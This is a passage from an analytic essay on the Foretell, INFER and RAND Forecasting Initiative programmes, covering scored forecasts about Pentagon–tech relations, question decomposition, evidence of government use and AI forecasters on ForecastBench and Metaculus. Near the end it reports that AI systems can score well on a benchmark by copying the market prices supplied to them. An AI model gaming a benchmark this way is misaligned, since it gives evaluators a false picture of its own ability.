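Only one of the two conditions can come true, so only one of the forecasts can be scored. A difference between the forecasts also wouldn't prove that doubling the budget leads to more purchases. If Congress is more likely to double the budget when the unit is already doing well, forecasters should expect more purchases with a doubled budget, even if the money itself makes no difference.

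### The forecasts and what happened

Public data can now settle six of the forecasts on which the stakeholders and the crowd both gave figures:

| Metric and period | Stakeholders | Crowd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the military, June 2024 | 29% | 31% | 38% |
| Big-tech revenue, July 2023 to June 2024 | $2.5 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| Japanese scrambles against Chinese aircraft, April 2023 to March 2024 | 595 | 599 | 479 |
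| Chinese forces fire on a vessel in the South China Sea, six months | 24% | 15% | No |
| China seizes a Taiwanese-held feature there, six months | 16% | 8% | No |
| Acknowledged Chinese attack on Vietnam, India or Taiwan, six months | 9% | 9% | No |

The crowd and the experts erred in the same direction on all three quantities. On military confidence and revenue, their errors were larger than the gap between the two expert groups' forecasts.

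The military metric counts people who tell Gallup they have "some" or "very little" confidence in the military. In June 2024, 27 percent said "some" and 11 percent said "very little", for a total of 38 percent, according to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2024). Forecasters on Foretell had cited the withdrawal from Afghanistan as a reason confidence might fall, and Gallup did find a further decline after it. But the crowd's forecast stayed at 31 percent, about where it had been in 2021. The crowd sided with the less hopeful group, whose forecast was closer to the result than the hopeful group's. However, the two groups' forecasts were only three points apart, less than the survey's four-point margin of error, and the result was seven points above the higher one.

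The revenue metric is the sum of four quarters of revenue from company filings. For the year to June 2024, Amazon reported about $604 billion, Apple $386 billion, Alphabet $328 billion, Microsoft $245 billion and Meta (formerly Facebook) $150 billion, a total of $1.71 trillion. The less hopeful group and the crowd were again closer, but their forecasts were still about $600 billion too high. A year earlier the crowd had underestimated how fast these companies would grow in the pandemic, and now it expected the boom to continue. By the time the question closed in August 2022, the crowd had cut its forecast to $1.94 trillion, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook* (2021).

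Updating did not improve the crowd's forecasts of Japanese fighter scrambles. Japan scrambled fighters 669 times in fiscal 2023, according to *Japan Scrambles Military Aircraft 669 Times in FY2023*, but the metric counted only the 479 responses to Chinese aircraft. The crowd's first forecast was 25 percent too high. Scrambles against Chinese aircraft then surged, reaching 571 between April and December 2021, according to Ryall's *Chinese, Russian warplanes force Japan to scramble its fighters*. By April 2022 the crowd had raised its forecast for fiscal 2023 to 705 and expected 771 the year after, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the number of Japanese Air Force responses to threats* (2021). It gave a 90 percent chance that the fiscal 2024 figure would exceed 483, but the actual figure was 464, according to Takahashi's *Japanese Fighter Jets Scrambled 704 Times in FY2024*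 (2025).

The crowd did better on the China questions, although the comparison is inexact. The stakeholders answered before mid-August 2021, so their six-month period ended early in 2022. The crowd's questions moved forward each month, and its 4 November forecast covered December to May. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Chinese military or other maritime security forces fire* (2021) required a weapon to be fired with lethal intent, which excluded the water cannon that Chinese ships used against Philippine supply boats in November 2021. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Chinese People's Liberation Army (PLA) seize control* (2021), an earlier, fixed-date version of the question about Taiwanese-held features, resolved as "Did not happen" for August 2021 to March 2022.

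On the shooting question, the crowd's 15 percent gets a Brier score of 0.045 and the stakeholders' 24 percent gets 0.115. But the lower forecast always scores better when an event doesn't happen. For the same reason, the stakeholders scored better on whether the United States would acknowledge within a year that an autonomous drone had identified and killed a human target. They said 10 percent, the crowd said 17, and no such acknowledgement came. A few events that were unlikely to begin with can't show whose probabilities were better.

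The evidence on other metrics is only partial. The crowd expected 19.6 of the Defense Innovation Unit's prototypes to lead to large purchases in 2023, and the stakeholders expected 14.8. The unit reports a cumulative total of 62 such transitions from more than 450 prototype contracts. The crowd's figure looks high, since it would be almost a third of that total in one year, but the total doesn't show how many transitions happened in 2023.

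The crowd also expected the Pentagon to keep funding about 5.6 percent of highly cited American AI papers through 2023, while the stakeholders expected a decline to 3.5 percent. The figure for 2021 was 4.4 percent, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of highly cited U.S. AI publications* (2021). That favours the stakeholders' expectation of a decline, although their forecast was for 2023.

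The most important question without a published resolution is the one on the value of big-tech defence contracts, the only one of the three decisive metrics that measured the relationship itself. It depended on data from Bloomberg Government, a subscription service. The archive lists the questions on revenue, Japanese flights and Defense Innovation Unit transitions as still awaiting resolution. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be an organized employee protest* (2022) is marked as suspended. It would have been hard to resolve anyway, because judges could disagree about what counts as an organised protest. For example, Fortune (2021) reported that when Google considered bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract in November 2021, a union of 800 Alphabet workers tweeted that "workers will fight this" and employees posted mocking memes on internal forums.

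The stakeholders' five-year forecast period ended in 2026. The survey had defined a better relationship as a greater flow of information, technology and talent between the two sides. By May of that year Google had a new AI contract with the Pentagon, and Nolan judged that its employees had little leverage left to resist it. The contract is the kind of change the hopeful group expected, but one company's contract can't establish whether the relationship improved overall. The hopeful group was also further off than the other group on both military confidence and revenue. Distrust of the military had risen more than either group forecast, and 65 percent of the stakeholders had said that more distrust would damage the relationship. Either distrust mattered less than they thought or something else outweighed it, and the 19 forecasts cannot show which.

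## The years at Maryland and RAND, and the arrival of AI forecasters

CSET had chosen Foretell's questions itself or built them from interviews with experts. On 31 January 2022 Adam Russell, the chief scientist at ARLIS, told Foretell's forecasters that the platform now belonged to INFER and that US government policymakers would define the questions. Russell wrote in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (2022) that the answers would "directly support future policy guidance and resource decisions". ARLIS and Cultivate Labs ran the programme. The Defense Department funds ARLIS as a research centre, but the money for INFER came from Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaking foundation. As far as the public statements show, the agencies did not pay for the forecasts they received, so their interest is weaker evidence of demand than a contract would have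 been.

The more than 2,000 people who had joined Foretell could sign in to the new site with their old accounts. Russell announced that the site would add biotechnology and climate change to AI and computing, and by 2023 forecasters were also answering questions on North Korean nuclear tests and sanctions against Russia. ARLIS planned separate sites for people inside the government. When RAND took over two years later, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) still described classified sites as a goal "in the future".

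### From scenarios to a tree of questions

Whereas CSET's first method started from several imagined futures, INFER started from one broad question and divided it, which Cultivate called issue decomposition. Cultivate had adapted this procedure from techniques that American intelligence analysts use, and Foretell contributed to it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a tree with the strategic question at the top, *drivers* below it, and *signals* at the bottom. Drivers are the forces that directly influence how the issue develops, and analysts can split a large one into *sub-drivers*. Signals are the specific metrics or events that forecasters can predict.

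The strategic question on the platform's *Artificial Intelligence* page was whether the American advantage in AI would grow or diminish. A related forecast question, opened on the day of Russell's announcement, was what percentage of new AI doctorates among US residents would go to people who were Asian, Black, Hispanic or multiracial. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In Stanford University's 2022 AI Report, what percentage of new US resident* (2022) explains the question by citing a claim by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that America's competitive advantage will grow as the field becomes more diverse.

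The forecast is useful to an official only if that claim is true, and the crowd was not asked about it. CSET's 2021 study of the Pentagon and Silicon Valley had the same gap, because it left such questions to its experts' opinions. A tree makes such assumptions easier to see by showing each one as a line between two boxes, but it doesn't test them.

INFER called the last step *recomposition*, combining the forecasts to address the strategic question. CSET had used a formula for this and let readers choose the weights. INFER relied on managers, data analysts and subject experts to judge how the forecasts interacted, and they could present the result as a dashboard, a written summary or an index. This probably suited officials better than a single number based on arbitrary weights. The result is also harder to check afterwards, since a written summary gives no figure to compare with what happened.

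By 2023 INFER was building the trees in workshops with experts from inside and outside the government. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) describes workshops on Iran's nuclear capabilities and its influence on armed groups, and a separate decomposition of possible disruptions to chip supply chains. Analysts received periodic reports on the forecasts. For the October report on Iran, a language model drafted summaries of the reasons forecasters had written, and the November report included a heatmap of how each forecast affected the larger issue.

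INFER also put some questions to other groups for comparison. It shared questions on AI, biofuels and the internet with Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's forecasting programme. It also asked people attending the Phoenix Challenge, a seminar for senior officials and policy experts, about AI's effect on mass media and misinformation. INFER reported "striking differences" between the attendees' forecasts and the crowd's about the immediate risks. CSET had done something similar with its experts in 2021.

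### RAND takes over, and the platform closes

RAND began running the platform with Cultivate in February 2024 and launched it under the new name in September. Unlike Maryland and Georgetown, RAND offered a large staff of policy researchers who could use the forecasts in their own work. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024), forecasters made 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year. The initiative had 50 Pro Forecasters, chosen for their track records, and hired six of them to advise RAND analysts. As a team, the Pros consistently scored better than the crowd.

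In May 2025 RAND (2025) still said the initiative aimed to become "the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions". The programme has ended, according to the archive that replaced the platform, but the archive gives no date or reason, and RAND does not appear to have announced either.

The initiative probably closed during 2026, judging by its number of seasons. It had seven in all, according to the archive. Foretell had two, and INFER called 2024 its third, which makes five through 2024. If the initiative continued to run one season a year, the remaining two were 2025 and 2026.

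According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts over those seven seasons. The platform published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. These totals almost certainly include Foretell's years, because the archive contains Foretell's season tables and questions that opened in 2020. By the archive's count, forecasters wrote 183,752 rationales, about nine for every ten forecasts, despite the incentive to keep good ideas from their rivals. The count doesn't measure how much they held back.

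### The record on AI and chips

The archive does not divide its totals by subject, so it does not show how many questions were about what AI systems could do and how many were about related indicators, such as publications and chip sales. One forecaster on the AI topic's leaderboard had answered 21 questions by autumn 2024, so the topic had at least that many.

Few of the known questions were about AI models themselves. One was whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 in 2023. Others were about doctorates, citations, factories and company revenue. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Which country or union will publish the second most AI related patents* (2022) and its *Which country will have published the second most top tiered journal articles* (2022) were about national rankings. Such figures come from established databases, which makes the questions easy to resolve, but they are weak evidence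 of whether a model can write software or prove a theorem.

Four resolved questions show how the crowd did:

| Question | Crowd's final forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI release GPT-5 to the public in 2023? | 2% yes | No |
| Who will rank second in citations of high-impact AI papers in 2022? | EU 59%, United States 31%, India 7%, China 2% | EU |
| What share of the top five chip-equipment makers' revenue will come from China in 2021? | 44% on the range from 25% to 30% | In that range |
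| Will Intel start volume production of a 3-nanometre chip by 17 September 2023? | 5% yes | No |

The crowd's favoured answer was right every time, but some questions tested its forecasting ability more than others. The archive's "final crowd forecast" is the last one before a question closed. For the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, that forecast came at the end of the period the question covered, when it was already clear that GPT-5 had not been released. The Intel forecast has the same weakness.

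Citations were somewhat harder to predict. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Which country or union will have the second most citations* (2022) closed on 1 January 2023, before the data came out, with forecasts from 45 people. The crowd's Brier score was about 0.27, compared with 0.8 for a forecast that gave the five answers equal probability. But a country's rank in citations usually changes slowly, so looking up the previous years would have given forecasters a good start.

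The best test of the four is the oldest, a Foretell question CSET wrote for its semiconductor scenarios. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020) closed on 20 April 2021, more than eight months before the year ended. The crowd's score was about 0.43, again compared with 0.8 for an even spread. Forecasters had put another 29 percent on the next range up, so they were roughly right about the level and reasonably unsure of it.

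The last forecast can also mislead in the other direction. The chip question covered Intel, Samsung and TSMC. Samsung and TSMC both started production in time, yet the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Of the following companies, which will start volume production* (2022) lists a final forecast of 0 percent for each. The staff had most likely settled those two answers early, which left no live forecast at the end. A fair assessment of the whole archive would compare forecasts at a fixed point in the period each question was open, such as a third of the way through. That should be possible, because the archive keeps a daily crowd forecast for each scored question.

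### Did the government use the forecasts?

The programme often described its government users. INFER said it supported organisations including the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the State Department, and listed allocating resources as one use of its forecasts. In 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative reported collecting forecasts for a "U.S. government stakeholder" on economic crises, the South China Sea, Chinese AI and Syria. Its forecasts on Russian disinformation ahead of the German elections went to RAND's own researchers.

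None of these statements identifies a decision that a forecast changed. They describe forecasts that supported, informed or contributed to something, and many are about what would happen later. No official or outside reviewer appears to have publicly credited a decision to the forecasts either. Intelligence agencies seldom explain what influenced their judgments, so some uses may not be public. Still, the programme's stated purpose for nearly five years was to support American policymakers, and one named example would have greatly helped to show that it did.

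There is better evidence that researchers used the platform. A RAND team studying China's chip industry asked the crowd when China might make its own advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. The team wanted to compare the crowd with RAND analysts, and team member Ying Yi Dang expected the results to "help inform proposed policy actions". In May 2026 RAND published a comparison of the crowd with a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), which summarises the RAND report of the same name, the two groups identified similar influences and the experts were slightly more accurate.

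That result deserves caution, partly because the forecasts were for 2026 and 2030, and those for 2030 cannot be scored yet. The experts also emphasised how little time China had. If that led them to give lower probabilities, they would score better whenever a breakthrough failed to arrive, as the crowd did on Foretell's question about shooting in the South China Sea. Still, the comparison gives officials little reason to prefer a crowd when a panel of specialists is available.

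A few days later RAND published advice for intelligence analysts, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026). It presents forecasting as a way to "complement and enhance, not replace" established methods such as scenario planning. CSET had a similarly modest role in mind for forecasting in 2020.

### The questions become a test for machines

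A platform that publishes precise questions and records their answers also produces good material for testing AI. In early 2024 researchers used questions from five sites, including INFER, to test a language model that searched for news articles before making its forecasts. The forecasts were nearly as accurate overall as those of the human crowds.

A fixed set of old questions becomes a less reliable test of AI forecasters over time, because newer models may have been trained on the answers. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, avoids this by using only questions whose answers nobody knows when a model submits its forecasts. Its "dataset questions", which software generates from statistical series such as share prices and economic indicators, resemble Foretell's metrics. Its "market questions" come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative,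 so the benchmark has also tested AI models on questions that the RAND programme wrote to help officials.

Expert human forecasters clearly beat the best model on a set of 200 early questions from ForecastBench. By October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. (ForecastBench squares only the error on "yes", so these scores would be twice as large on Foretell's scale.) The median forecast from members of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The institute expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026.

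AI forecasters seem to have arrived a little early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

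The institute acknowledged that it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and was extrapolating from them. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a stake in the answer, objected strongly that the people in the 2024 sample had mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams forecast better than individuals. It also complained that an earlier model had largely copied the market prices it was given, with a correlation of 0.994.

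An AI system can score well on a benchmark that draws on crowd platforms by copying the crowd's forecasts. Dominus (2026) found that no forecaster on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the prices supplied with the market questions, after allowing for the 527 tests involved. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The finding weakens the claim that AI has independent insight into such questions, but it doesn't show that human experts have an advantage either.

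In each tournament, Metaculus compares the bots with ten of its professional forecasters, who answer some of the same questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the ten best bots by 20 points per question on Metaculus's head-to-head score, where zero means equal accuracy. In spring 2026 the lead was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time.

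Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. But the teams are the better comparison, because luck has more effect when many individuals are ranked. On both benchmarks, the leading AI systems now perform about as well as the best human forecasters and much better than the ordinary volunteer.

Adding bots to a team does not always make its forecasts more accurate. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best bots did. Metaculus had found the same pattern in the spring, when accuracy held steady for teams of two to ten bots and then declined as weaker ones joined.

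### What became cheap

Foretell spent much of its effort on finding forecasters and keeping them active. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. A bot can also revise its forecast every morning, which Foretell's volunteers often didn't do.

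AI can also help write questions. Good Judgment already uses it to draft them, and Cassi's system generates its own sub-questions, but only ones that should improve the forecast of a question somebody has already asked. Deciding that employee protests are a sign of how the Pentagon and Silicon Valley get along, or that trade is a measure of political tension, is a judgment about what matters to an official. Accurate forecasts on the resulting questions don't show whether that judgment was right.

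An AI system could produce the pairs of conditional forecasts that Page wanted, one with a policy and one without, for dozens of policies in an afternoon. But half of those forecasts could never be scored, because each policy is either adopted or not. The results from ForecastBench and Metaculus concern ordinary forecasts, so they are not evidence that AI systems can estimate the effect of a choice.

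Getting officials to use the forecasts may be harder still. De Neufville argues that a single probability was never much help to a decision maker, who also needs to know why something is likely and what would change it. He thinks AI could supply those explanations quickly enough to be useful. Perhaps it can, but INFER was already giving government analysts written reasons, summaries and heatmaps in 2023, and its public record still doesn't include any decision that changed because of them.
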